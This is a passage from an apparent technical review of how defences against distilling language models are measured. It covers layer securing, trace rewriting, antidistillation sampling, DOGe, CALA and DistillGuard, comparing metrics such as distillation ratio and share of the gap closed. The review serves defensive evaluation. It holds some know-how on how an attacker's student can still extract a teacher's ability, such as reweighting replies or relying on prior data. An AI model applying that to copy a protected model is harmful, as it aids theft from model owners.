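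Practice alone can't explain the result, because the fully secured student trained on the same questions and scored only 24.45%. The student also needed some of the teacher's layers. For secured layers from the twenty-first onwards, the MMLU score stays between 49% and 51%, regardless of their position. Llama2-7B itself would probably score about the same after training on the attack set. Training the undamaged teacher on the same 51,000 examples would test this directly, and the result would be a fairer denominator than 45.83%.

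Correcting for chance pushes a ratio above 100% even higher. The nineteenth-layer student's 105% on MMLU becomes 111%, because subtracting 25 points from both scores leaves the student's lead unchanged but reduces the score it is divided by.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers check whether the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training or test data, and consider removing any overlap. The paper is about attacks on image classifiers, but the advice also applies here. Researchers could compare the two halves of Huang and colleagues' attack set, since training a student only on the Alpaca half would show how much of the MMLU score depends on exam practice.

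A student can also beat its teacher without any extra data, if it starts out more capable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on the answers of much weaker ones, and the strong students consistently outscored their teachers. The proposed explanation is that the students already had the abilities they needed, and the teachers' answers were enough to draw them out. An attacker whose own model is nearly as good as the target could likewise get a ratio near or above 100% while taking little from the target.

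### Choosing a baseline for the student's score

Chance is the right zero point only if the student scored at chance before distillation. An attacker who uses an API normally starts with a capable model, so subtracting the 25 points expected from chance leaves most of the student's earlier ability in the result.

The undistilled student, meaning the attacker's model before any training on the teacher's outputs, is a better starting point. Scoring it takes almost no compute because it needs no training, but researchers have often not reported what their students started from. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that 29 did not say which weights the copy started from. Of the other 18, nine trained copies from scratch, seven started with pre-trained weights and two tried both.

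Some of the improvement over the undistilled student may come from the training itself, because any reasonable set of worked examples would teach the student the expected answer format and give it practice. To measure this, a tester trains the same student on the same prompts with answers from another source, such as a public answer key, human writers or an open model the attacker could use anyway.

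At the other end of the scale, the teacher's score may be out of reach for a small student even when there is no defence at all. A student of the undefended teacher shows how far this attacker could have got. With both ends in place, the share of the gap closed is

$$G = \frac{S_{\text{defended}} - S_{\text{undistilled}}}{S_{\text{undefended}} - S_{\text{undistilled}}}$$

where each S is a student's score. A value of 0 means that training on the defended outputs gained the attacker nothing, and a value of 1 means that the defence had no effect on the student.

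An invented example shows how much G and the distillation ratio can differ. The teacher scores 80% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and two defences, A and B, are being evaluated.

| Model | Score | Distillation ratio | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 25% | 31% | – |
| Undistilled student | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Student trained without the teacher | 66% | 83% | 50% |
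| Student under defence A | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Student under defence B | 69% | 86% | 75% |
| Student of the undefended teacher | 72% | 90% | 100% |

Defence A stopped all transfer, yet its distillation ratio is 75%. Its chance-corrected ratio, 64%, is almost as misleading. Defence B's distillation ratio is only 11 points higher than Defence A's, but it let the attacker keep three quarters of the possible gain. In this set-up, a distillation ratio of 75% means no transfer and 90% means full transfer.

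The table also shows that the undistilled student's score may be too low a starting point, because half of the undefended student's gain was available without the teacher. If the starting point is 66% instead, the student under defence B achieved (69 − 66)/(72 − 66), or 50%, of the gain that required the teacher. Under defence A, the attacker would have done better without using the teacher.

Burns and colleagues use the same form of measure in their weak-to-strong experiments, under the name "performance gap recovered":

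$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the score of the weak teacher, "weak-to-strong" is the score of the strong student trained on the teacher's answers, and "strong ceiling" is the score of the same student trained on correct answers. When a model from the GPT-4 family learned from a GPT-2-level teacher, it typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak score and the strong ceiling on language tasks, and nearly 80% with a training method that reinforced its own confident predictions. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same formula.

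PGR and the share of the gap closed use the same arithmetic but set 0% at different scores, so the two percentages can't be compared. PGR is 0% when the student matches its teacher's score, so any positive value means that the student has scored higher than its teacher. The share of the gap closed is 0% when the student is still at its own starting score, and the calculation doesn't use the teacher's score.

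Both measures become meaningless when the score that should mark 100% is lower than the score that should mark 0%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls PGR invalid if the weak model outscores the strong ceiling. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences that alter or restrict a teacher's replies, contains a similar case for distillation. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the student scored 68.4% before distillation and 67.8% after training on the undefended teacher's replies. A student trained on replies without reasoning traces scored 31.4%. The formula then gives −37.0 divided by −0.6, or more than 6,000%, for a student that lost over half of its original score.

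Those numbers suggest that the experiment can't measure a defence on that benchmark, because there was no transfer to prevent. G is also nearly meaningless when the gap is positive but small, such as one point with an error of one point. Reporting the scores alongside G lets readers spot this. The 31.4% also overstates the damage to an attacker, who would notice the fall, discard the new student and go back to the original, which scored 68.4%.

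### What the attacker already had

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) take the idea of a no-teacher baseline furthest. They argue that much of what researchers count as theft comes from the attacker's prior knowledge, meaning data similar to the target's training data. In most published attacks, the attacker has plenty of such data.

In the main experiment, the attacker has a random part of the target's training data without the labels, uses the target to label it, and trains a copy on the results. One target classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, with 95.54% accuracy. A copy trained on 10% of the data reached 79.21%, and one trained on 50% reached 92.09%. The other target judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task called MNLI, with 83.64% accuracy. Copies trained on 10% and 50% of its data reached 77.85% and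 81.94%.

The distillation ratios for these results, 83% to 98%, make the theft look more severe than it was. Shafran and colleagues also trained models on the same data with its true labels, and these did about as well as the copies. Access to the target's full probabilities added about four points of accuracy when the attacker had little data, and this advantage disappeared as the data grew. For an attacker with half of the data, further queries using other images or sentences added at most 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNLI.

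They conclude that the target served mainly as a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the attacker could often have bought cheaply from human workers. On this view, an evaluation should count as extraction only what the attack adds beyond what the attacker's data would have made possible anyway.

The argument is strong for classifiers, which answer each query with one label or a short list of probabilities. It applies less well to language models, because a worked solution or a long reasoning trace contains far more than a label, and paying experts to write a hundred thousand of them would be expensive. The no-teacher student could therefore fall much further behind. The size of the gap would depend on the task and on what open models can already supply, so it has to be measured each time.

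The total score also matters if the owner worries that a dangerous ability will spread, because a student that has the ability is a problem wherever the ability came from. But the right figure for judging the defence is the increment over the no-teacher student, because no defence can remove what the attacker already had.

*Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* uses a no-teacher baseline to evaluate a defence for language models. In its scenario, an owner publishes a model's weights in a form that nobody can modify, and an attacker tries to distill this model, the teacher, into one that can be modified. The attacker can read the teacher's probabilities for every token. Scrambling trains the teacher to remain useful while making its ranking of the less likely tokens uninformative.

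The baseline is label smoothing, a common training technique that slightly softens the usual targets of 1 and 0 and requires no teacher. In the lettuce problem, where the teacher gave "14", "16" and "48" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, smoothed targets might be 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. These are just as soft, but they don't show that "16" is the more likely mistake. A scrambled teacher might give 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, which is worse than smoothing because it makes "48" look like the more likely mistake.

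Students of the scrambled teacher did worse than students trained with label smoothing, so by that standard the teacher's probabilities had negative value to the attacker. This result is much more informative than a low ratio of the student's score to the teacher's would be.

The comparison has a precedent in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), which found that label smoothing can accidentally make a model a worse teacher. In one experiment, a teacher trained with smoothing had an error rate of 0.59%, slightly lower than an ordinary teacher's, but its student's error rate was 0.91%, much higher than usual. Distilling from such teachers was no better than training the student directly with label smoothing, and sometimes worse, because smoothing had erased the information in the relative sizes of the logits.

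Label smoothing is a demanding baseline for the teacher's probabilities, but the comparison doesn't measure the value of the teacher's text. A scrambled model must still write good answers to be useful, so an attacker could save those answers and train on the text alone. To find out whether the teacher's answers give an advantage, a tester would need to compare the resulting student with one trained on answers from another source.

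### What the raw ratio can still rank

The raw ratio is reasonable for Huang and colleagues' purpose, which is to compare ways of protecting the same teacher. They point out that the denominator is the same whichever layers are secured. On a single benchmark, the chance-corrected ratio is therefore the raw ratio shifted and stretched by fixed amounts, so the two rank defences in the same order. A vendor who only wants to know which layers to hide can ignore the chance floor.

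For an average over several benchmarks, this holds only if the gaps are large or one student is ahead on every benchmark. The raw ADR weights each student's points by 1/B and the corrected ADR weights them by 1/(B − c), so the corrected ADR gives more weight to gains on multiple-choice tests. For example, a teacher might score 80% on a two-option test and 50% on a written test, while the student scores 65% and 0% under one defence and 50% and 12% under another. The first defence then looks better by raw ADR (41% against 43%), but the second looks better by corrected ADR (12% against 25%).

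ΔADR subtracts the fully secured model's ratio, which removes most of the floor even if the chance levels are unknown. Both students gain about the same number of points by guessing, so the subtraction cancels those points and puts zero close to chance performance. For Llama2-70B, ΔADR is 52.8 points with the last two layers secured and just below zero with the first two secured.

The top of the scale is still too low, however. A perfect copy of Llama2-70B would have a ΔADR of only 77.5 points. It would gain 37 points over the fully secured student on PIQA and 100 on GSM8K, so fully recovering a multiple-choice skill counts for less than fully recovering a written one. ΔADR also does not apply to an attacker who starts from a capable model, because the fully secured student starts from random weights. For that attacker, the baseline must be the undistilled student.

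The floor also affects the rule for choosing how many layers to secure, because the tolerance ε is a fraction of the fully secured baseline, and nearly all of that baseline comes from guessing. On the written-answer tests alone, the baseline would be almost zero, so a 5% tolerance would allow almost no increase over it. A limit set in points above the baseline would avoid this, since it would not depend on the number of multiple-choice tests in the set.

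## Which other scores are used, and do they judge a defence alike?

Hiding layers leaves the teacher's answers unchanged, so Huang and colleagues could divide every student's score by the same teacher score. A defence that alters the teacher's text can change the teacher's score too, and most papers on such defences use other measures. The choice among these measures can affect which defence appears stronger, and sometimes whether a defence appears to have worked.

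These measures can be defined using four test scores. T₀ is the undefended teacher's score, and T_D is the defended teacher's. S₀ is the score of a student trained on undefended outputs, and S_D is the score of the same student trained on defended outputs.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Distillation ratio | S_D / T₀ |
| Distillation effectiveness (DE) | S_D / S₀ |
| Student drop with a cap | S₀ − S_D, provided that T₀ − T_D ≤ ε |
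| Trade-off curve | S_D plotted against T_D for several strengths of the defence |

DE compares two students and leaves out the teacher. The drop is the same comparison in percentage points. The cap ε limits how much accuracy the teacher may lose. The curve shows the student's and teacher's scores separately.

The ratio and DE are linked by

$$\frac{S_D}{T_0} = \frac{S_D}{S_0} \times \frac{S_0}{T_0}$$

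The last factor is the ratio with no defence, so a low distillation ratio can come from a strong defence or from a student that would have learned little anyway.

### Trace rewriting, scored three ways

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence in which a second language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it. To find the rewriting instruction, the researchers used an automatic search in which a language model proposed candidates, favouring those that caused the largest average drop in the performance of three small proxy students (stand-ins for the attacker's unknown model). The winning instruction was to use a dense technical vocabulary, "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience".

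In the main experiment, a 120-billion-parameter model rewrote the traces of a 7-billion-parameter teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The teacher's GSM8K score rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, while the score of a Llama-3.2-3B student fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. These results give a distillation ratio of 9.7%, a DE of 0.15 and a drop of 49.1 points, all of which look like strong protection.

Ma and colleagues also trained two other students on the same traces:

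| Student | Undefended | Defended | Ratio | DE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 6.6% | 0.20 | 24.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 0.15 | 49.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 15.3% | 0.18 | 61.3 points |

The defence looks strongest against Llama-3.2-1B by the ratio, against Qwen2.5-1.5B by the drop, and against Llama-3.2-3B by DE, though the three DE values are too close together to rank with much confidence. The ratio and the drop give opposite orders because Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the most from the undefended traces, so its score had the furthest to fall and still ended up the highest.

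The paper's headline claim is that rewriting cuts student accuracy by "up to 61.3%". That figure is Qwen2.5-1.5B's drop in percentage points, and the relative drop is 82%. The paper also reports that stronger students are affected more. On GSM8K, the accuracy drops follow this trend but the DE values do not. On MATH, a set of competition problems, both do, with DE falling from 0.65 for the weakest student to 0.31 for the strongest.

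None of the three measures accounts for the student's ability before distillation. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* reports a GSM8K score of 43.5% for the undistilled Llama-3.2-3B. The two papers' set-ups differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between that score and the defended student's 8.6%. Since the attacker could go back to the undistilled student, the defence denied the attacker only the gain from 43.5% to 57.7%, about 14 points. A milder defence that held the student at 43.5% would have had a DE of 0.75 and a ratio of 49%, and served the owner equally well. The extra damage matters only if the attacker fails to notice it, for instance because the traces were a small part of a much larger training set.

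Ma and colleagues attribute the teacher's improvement to the rewriter, which corrected errors in the original traces. But an owner with a 120B model that can correct a 7B model's errors would probably sell access to the larger model instead. Runs in which the teacher rewrote its own traces give a better estimate of the effect of rewriting alone. When the 7B teacher did this, its score fell from 88.8% to 88.1% and the Llama-3.2-3B student scored 30.2%, for a DE of 0.52. When the 120B model was both teacher and rewriter, its score fell from 93.5% to 93.3% and the DE was 0.37.

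### Nine defences on three benchmarks

*DistillGuard*, which introduced the name DE, tests nine defence settings with the same procedure. The teacher is Qwen3-14B and the student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. The teacher answered each of 10,000 prompts once: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Each defence then modified the same stored answers, so differences between students can't come from variation in the teacher's original answers.

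Three settings had another model paraphrase the answers, lightly, substantially or completely. Three others replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One removed the reasoning and kept only the final answer, and two cut the text off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

The benchmarks were MATH-500, HumanEval+ and MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model marks from 1 to 10. The table gives each student's score with its DE in brackets. DC, or distillation cost, is the fraction of the teacher's own score that the defence destroys:

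$$\text{DC} = 1 - \frac{T_D}{T_0}$$

| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Mean DE | Mean DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 (1.000) | 91.5 (1.000) | 8.20 (1.000) | 1.000 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 (0.973) | 92.7 (1.013) | 8.08 (0.985) | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Substantial paraphrase | 63.4 (0.935) | 90.9 (0.993) | 8.24 (1.005) | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Complete paraphrase | 69.4 (1.024) | 90.2 (0.986) | 8.41 (1.026) | 1.012 | 0.070 |
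| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 (0.982) | 91.5 (1.000) | 7.84 (0.956) | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 (0.968) | 89.0 (0.973) | 7.75 (0.945) | 0.962 | 0.052 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 (0.982) | 93.9 (1.026) | 7.63 (0.930) | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 (0.463) | 93.9 (1.026) | 7.74 (0.944) | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| 512-token limit | 64.4 (0.950) | 93.3 (1.020) | 8.10 (0.988) | 0.986 | 0.046 |
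| 1,024-token limit | 67.4 (0.994) | 89.0 (0.973) | 8.11 (0.989) | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Of the 27 DE values, 26 lie between 0.930 and 1.026. The exception is the MATH-500 value for removing the reasoning, which more than halved the student's score, a fall of about twelve standard errors. The student lost nothing on code and only a little on conversation, so the mean DE of 0.811 for that defence doesn't show how much the effect varied by task.

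*DistillGuard* trained each student once and reports no error bars, but the error formula for a ratio allows a rough test. On MATH-500, a DE near 1 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a value would have to be below about 0.915 or above 1.085 to differ significantly from 1. None of the other eight values is outside that range. The lowest, 0.935, corresponds to a gap of 22 questions. Comparing the two students' answers question by question might show that this gap is significant, but the complete paraphrase scored above the baseline, which suggests that the gap is noise.

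On HumanEval+, the number of problems solved by each defended student is within four of the baseline. Even if the two students differed on only those four problems, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.125. So none of the 17 remaining values on these two benchmarks is clearly different from 1.

The nine MT-Bench values can't be tested for significance without the marks for individual conversations. If those marks vary by about 2 points from one conversation to the next, the largest fall, from 8.20 to 7.63, is just short of significant. A real effect is more plausible there than elsewhere because the score falls steadily as the share of wrong answers rises.

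Results in the appendix of *DistillGuard* undermine its conclusion that most of these defences are ineffective, because even undefended distillation barely helped the student. It brought no gain on MATH-500, lowered the HumanEval+ score by 3 points from 94.5, and raised the MT-Bench score by 0.16 from 8.04. A defence that blocked all transfer and left the student exactly as it started would therefore have had DE values of 1.009, 1.033 and 0.980 on the three benchmarks, almost indistinguishable from the values for defences that did nothing. This means the experiment cannot detect a defence that stops the student from learning unless the defence also damages the student.

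On MATH-500, removing the reasoning cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%, a DC of 0.839. *DistillGuard* attributes this drop to the loss of the reasoning itself. But the teacher had already finished its solution when the defence removed the working, so a correct final answer should have stayed correct. The software looked for the answer after markers such as an equals sign, and may often have extracted the wrong fragment. If so, the student was trained on many wrong answers, as well as lacking the steps. Missing steps can do great damage on their own, however. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on final answers alone, it scored 5.2% on GSM8K.

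### A damaged teacher in the denominator

Dividing by the defended teacher's score might seem fairer than dividing by the undefended teacher's, since the defended model is the one the attacker actually queried, but it rewards the wrong thing. *DistillGuard*'s MATH-500 results are an example:

| Student trained on | Student | Divided by undefended teacher | Divided by defended teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
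| Undefended answers | 67.8% | 86% | – |
| Answers without reasoning | 31.4% | 40% | 249% |

The student lost more than half its score, yet the ratio to the defended teacher is almost three times the original 86%, because the teacher's score fell by a larger proportion. The error can also make a defence look better than it is. On MATH, rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy by about 22 points, which would lower the ratio even if the student had learned as much as before.

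Subtracting the student's score from the teacher's has the same problem. The appendix on conflict-aware adapters lists this gap for the defended teacher and its student. As the defence got stronger, the student's GSM8K score fell from 55.5% to 34.2%, but the teacher's fell even more, so the gap narrowed from 34.2 to 30.9 points. The weakest setting therefore had the best result on this measure.

T₀ therefore belongs in the denominator, and damage to the teacher needs its own score.

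### A limit on the teacher's loss

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) includes the limit in its goal, which is for the defended teacher to score at least T₀ − ε while its student scores far below one trained on the original teacher. The method retrains only the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. The training objective rewards correct answers and pushes the probabilities away from those of a proxy student. The push applies only to reasoning tokens, so that the final answer stays intact.

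The accuracy of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, changed by +1.5 points on GSM8K, +0.8 on MATH, −0.1 on CommonsenseQA and −2.4 on ARC-challenge. A Llama-3.2-1B student lost between 9.0 and 20.8 points on these tests, and a Gemma-3-1b-it student lost between 20.4 and 39.0. Whether the teacher passes depends on the limit ε, which the definition does not set. If ε is 2 points, the teacher fails on ARC-challenge.

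The drops are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the comparison student in two ways. It is a student of the undefended teacher in the section on metrics, but the unmodified pre-trained model in the caption to the main results. In the first case, the drop measures how much the defence reduced the value of the teacher's outputs. In the second, it measures how much training on the defended outputs worsened the attacker's model, and there is no evidence of how much the student would have learned from undefended outputs.

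The largest drop was 39.0 points on CommonsenseQA, which left Gemma with roughly a fifth of its former score. This implies that its score fell from about 49% to about 10%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The student may have stopped giving answers in a usable form, which is a different failure from lacking the knowledge to answer correctly.

A parameter λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0.00001, it gave only modest protection. At the default of 0.00003, the teacher still performed well and the student did badly. At 0.0001, both teacher and student scored close to zero, so the model would be unusable even though its DE and distillation ratio would be near-perfect.

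### How antidistillation sampling works

Savani and colleagues designed antidistillation sampling around this trade-off. The method uses a proxy student to estimate how much training on each token would harm a student model.

Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on a set of held-out problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. If a student trains on one more token x, its weights change slightly and so does ℓ. To first order, the change is proportional to

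$$\Delta(x) = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P) \big\rangle$$

where θ_P stands for the proxy's weights. A positive value means that learning to write x makes the proxy worse at the task. Calculating this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of every reply.

The inner product has another meaning that makes it cheap to estimate. It is also the rate at which log p(x) changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ_P), which is the direction that makes the proxy worse. The owner can therefore calculate g once, save two copies of the proxy, and compare their predictions:

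$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P - \epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here ε is a small step, unrelated to the cap on the teacher's loss. Tokens that the worsened copy finds more likely than the improved copy get a positive value. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_T) + \lambda \hat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

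where θ_T stands for the teacher's weights, τ is the temperature (higher values make the choice more random) and λ is the strength of the defence.

In the lettuce problem, the teacher gave "14", "16" and "48" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Suppose the estimated harms are −1, +2 and +1, with λ = 0.5 and τ = 1. The new probabilities are about 0.69, 0.27 and 0.04. The teacher still usually writes "14", but it writes "16" more than three times as often as before.

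Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, so the proxy and the student came from different families. On GSM8K, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% cut the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 72% to 68% cut the student's from 52% to as low as 40%.

Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with temperature sampling, which only makes the teacher's choices more random. With temperature sampling, the same 4-point loss on MMLU left the student at about 52%. On GSM8K, the student fell below its undistilled score only when temperature sampling had lowered the teacher's score to 20%, while antidistillation sampling achieved this with the teacher at 70%. As a further control, they shuffled the estimated harms among the tokens and flipped their signs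 at random, to test whether the estimates carry useful information or merely add noise of the right size.

The MMLU result again depends on the measure, and the loss looks milder by DE. The student's accuracy fell from 52% to 40%, which gives a DE of 0.77, or a 23% loss. Guessing earns 25%, so the student lost 12 of its 27 points above chance, or 44%. Guessing keeps DE above zero, as it does the distillation ratio.

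### Comparing two curves

Conflict-aware logit adapters (CALA) move most of this work from generation to training. The owner leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a small add-on that adjusts the teacher's logits. One training objective makes the text harder to learn from, again with the help of a proxy student. Another keeps the adjusted probabilities close to the teacher's. When the two objectives conflict, the method gives the first more weight so that preserving quality doesn't cancel the defence. At generation time, the owner multiplies the adjustment by a strength between 0 and 1.

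The teacher and student were the same models that Savani and colleagues used. The table gives GSM8K averages over three seeds. Another language model marked fluency out of 100 and was told to ignore whether the mathematics was right. For the share of the gap closed, 0% is the undistilled student's score of 43.5%, and 100% is the score of the student distilled from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.9.

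| Method | Teacher | Student | Share of the gap closed | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 89.4% | 57.5% | 100% | 97 |
| High temperature | 59.8% | 56.1% | 90% | 37 |
| Antidistillation sampling, 1 | 89.2% | 60.5% | 121% | 96 |
| Antidistillation sampling, 2 | 84.5% | 56.3% | 91% | 88 |
| Antidistillation sampling, 3 | 79.1% | 50.8% | 52% | 65 |
| Antidistillation sampling, 4 | 66.3% | 40.4% | −22% | 37 |
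| CALA, 1 | 89.4% | 56.1% | 90% | 98 |
| CALA, 2 | 83.0% | 52.2% | 62% | 94 |
| CALA, 3 | 79.9% | 47.7% | 30% | 88 |
| CALA, 4 | 68.2% | 39.2% | −31% | 79 |

When the teacher scored about 80%, the student kept 30% of its possible gain under CALA and 52% under antidistillation sampling. The DE values, 0.83 and 0.88, make the two defences look almost equal because each student already had most of its score before distillation. At the strongest settings, the student's score under CALA varied by 5.5 points (one standard deviation) between seeds, so the small difference there means little.

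Neither defence protected much while the teacher's accuracy stayed near 89%. The student scored 3 points higher under antidistillation sampling than under ordinary sampling, though that difference is within the variation between seeds. Savani and colleagues had reported a 9-point fall in the student's accuracy at the same teacher accuracy. The two papers used different strengths, temperatures and training lengths, and the rival's method may not have been tuned as carefully as the new one. Their undefended students also scored differently, at 65% and 57.5%, even though both papers used the same teacher, student model and benchmark. A student's accuracy in one paper is therefore a poor basis for judging a defence in another.

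### Why a curve is better than one number

Most of these defences have an adjustable strength, so a single DE or ratio describes only the setting the researchers chose. An owner who can't give up more than a point of accuracy needs results near 89%, and a result from the strongest setting doesn't help. A curve across settings lets each owner apply a different limit to the same experiment.

The best defence can also change along the curve. On MMLU, CALA kept the teacher at 72.2% accuracy with the student at 50.9%, while the teacher scored at most 69.5% under antidistillation sampling. But antidistillation sampling lowered the student further, to 43.6% with the teacher at 62.3%, whereas CALA's lowest student score was 47.0% with the teacher at 63.5%. An owner who needs 70% teacher accuracy would choose CALA, and one who will accept 62% might choose antidistillation sampling. These results come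 from single runs, but averaging the two ends of the curve would hide this difference.

A curve also makes it easy to compare a defence with a crude alternative. For example, a student score of 56% is only 1.5 points below the 57.5% that ordinary sampling gives with no drawbacks.

Curves need error bars in both directions because the teacher's score is uncertain too. On MATH, making antidistillation sampling two and a half times as strong raised the teacher's score from 58.2% to 59.9%, although a stronger defence would be expected to lower it. The four student scores all lay between 13.1% and 14.0%, while the undistilled student scored 9.7%. A line through such points would suggest a trade-off that the data don't support.

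The most useful single number to report is the student's score at a stated teacher accuracy, shown next to the scores of the undistilled and undefended students. The accuracy threshold still needs a justification. Libon and colleagues treat settings as high-utility if the teacher solves at least 70% of GSM8K. If the teacher normally solves 90%, a drop to 70% gives a DC of only 0.22 but triples the number of wrong answers the customer gets. DC understates the harm most when the teacher is very accurate, because it measures the loss as a share of the answers the teacher normally gets right.

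### Costs to users that accuracy misses

Accuracy doesn't capture damage to the reasoning, and automatic readability measures can miss it too. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and low values usually indicate fluent writing. Ma and colleagues found a perplexity of 2.33 for the original traces, 2.31 under antidistillation sampling and 1.42 under DOGe. The altered traces had such low perplexity because they were repetitive, which made them easy to predict.

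Scores from a language model put the traces in a more sensible order. On a scale from 1 to 5, the original traces averaged 4.01, the rewritten ones 3.83, antidistillation sampling 2.71 and DOGe 2.40. The score of 3.83 may be generous, because the rewriting instruction deliberately makes the text hard for non-specialists and the judge is not a typical customer. Li and colleagues also used a judge, which rated between 19% and 31% of DOGe's traces as unnatural, depending on the benchmark. They took this as evidence that most outputs pass unnoticed, but a customer might not tolerate that many odd answers.

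Fluent reasoning can also be wrong. In a blinded check of 100 GSM8K traces, people looked for correct steps, a complete explanation and an answer that followed from it. Both teachers were about 79% accurate. The traces were judged valid in 36 of 50 cases for CALA and 31 of 50 for antidistillation sampling, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.33). Among traces with a correct final answer, 6 of 42 from CALA and 9 of 40 from antidistillation sampling had faulty reasoning.

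Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, limit the change to the text directly by requiring the defended teacher's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original to stay below a budget. This divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows quickly if the defended model often writes text to which the original assigns low probability. In the lettuce example, the change from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.69, 0.27 and 0.04 gives a divergence of about 0.18. The budget needs no benchmark, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a wrong number. Allouah and colleagues also want generation cost and trace quality reported alongside the student's score.

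Defences can substantially slow generation and increase memory use. In the CALA experiments, the undefended teacher produced about 830 tokens per second, the teacher with the adapter about 710, and antidistillation sampling about 465. Antidistillation sampling also nearly doubled peak memory, because the proxy has to run alongside the teacher. Savani and colleagues said in a talk that their antidistillation method was not yet practical.

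Partly secured models need a different measure of harm to the customer. Hiding layers doesn't change the model's answers, so DC is zero however many layers the vendor hides, but the customer loses the ability to adapt the model to its own work. A tester can measure this with a customisation score, by training the exposed layers on the customer's task, training all the layers on the same data, and dividing the first result by the second. A vendor looking only at distillation ratios would have no reason to leave any layer exposed.

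## How much does the score depend on the simulated attacker?

A distillation score depends on both the defence and the attack used to test it. In one experiment, two students trained on the same replies from a defended teacher scored 34% and 52% on GSM8K. The only difference was how much weight their training put on each reply.

### A measured ratio is a lower bound

Let r stand for an attacker's resources, such as queries, prompts, a starting model and computing power, and let A(r) be the set of attacks that those resources allow. The ratio that matters to the owner is the one that the best of these attacks would reach:

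$$R^{*}(r) = \max_{a \in A(r)} R(a)$$

Apart from sampling error, the ratio R(a) measured for any one attack is a lower bound on the maximum, R\*(r), and trying more attacks can only raise that bound. A tester who tries many attacks should score the best one again on fresh questions, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. R\*(r) never falls as r grows, because an attacker can leave extra resources unused.

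An upper bound would need a proof that no attack does better. *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* attempts such a proof for teachers that randomly alter their outputs. It derives the smallest error a student can reach, given the size of the alterations and the number of queries. For some kinds of alteration, the error stays above a fixed level unless the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial. This error is the student's distance from the teacher, which does not translate directly into a benchmark score because a student can solve a problem differently from the teacher.

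### A game between teacher and student

Allouah and colleagues model the contest as a game in which each side has a budget. The teacher moves first and may change the probabilities of its replies, as long as their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original stays within ε. The student then weights each reply for training. Its budget, ρ, limits how far the weighted data may diverge from the data as collected.

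If v(x, y) is the amount by which training on reply y to prompt x helps the student, the game is

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,]$$

where π_rel is the defended teacher that the owner releases and π_eff is the mix of replies that the student effectively trains on. With ρ = 0 the student is passive and takes the replies as they come. With a larger budget its best response is

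$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, v(x,y)}$$

where η grows with ρ.

Suppose half of a teacher's replies are clear solutions worth +1 to the student, 30% are muddled and worth 0, and 20% are strings of repeated words worth −1. With η = 1, their shares of the student's training data become 78%, 17% and 4%, and the average value rises from 0.30 to 0.74. This requires a budget of about 0.19. A reply that the teacher never gives has a share of zero for any η, so this kind of attacker can only choose among replies the teacher already gives.

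The teacher's best response has the same form with the sign reversed:

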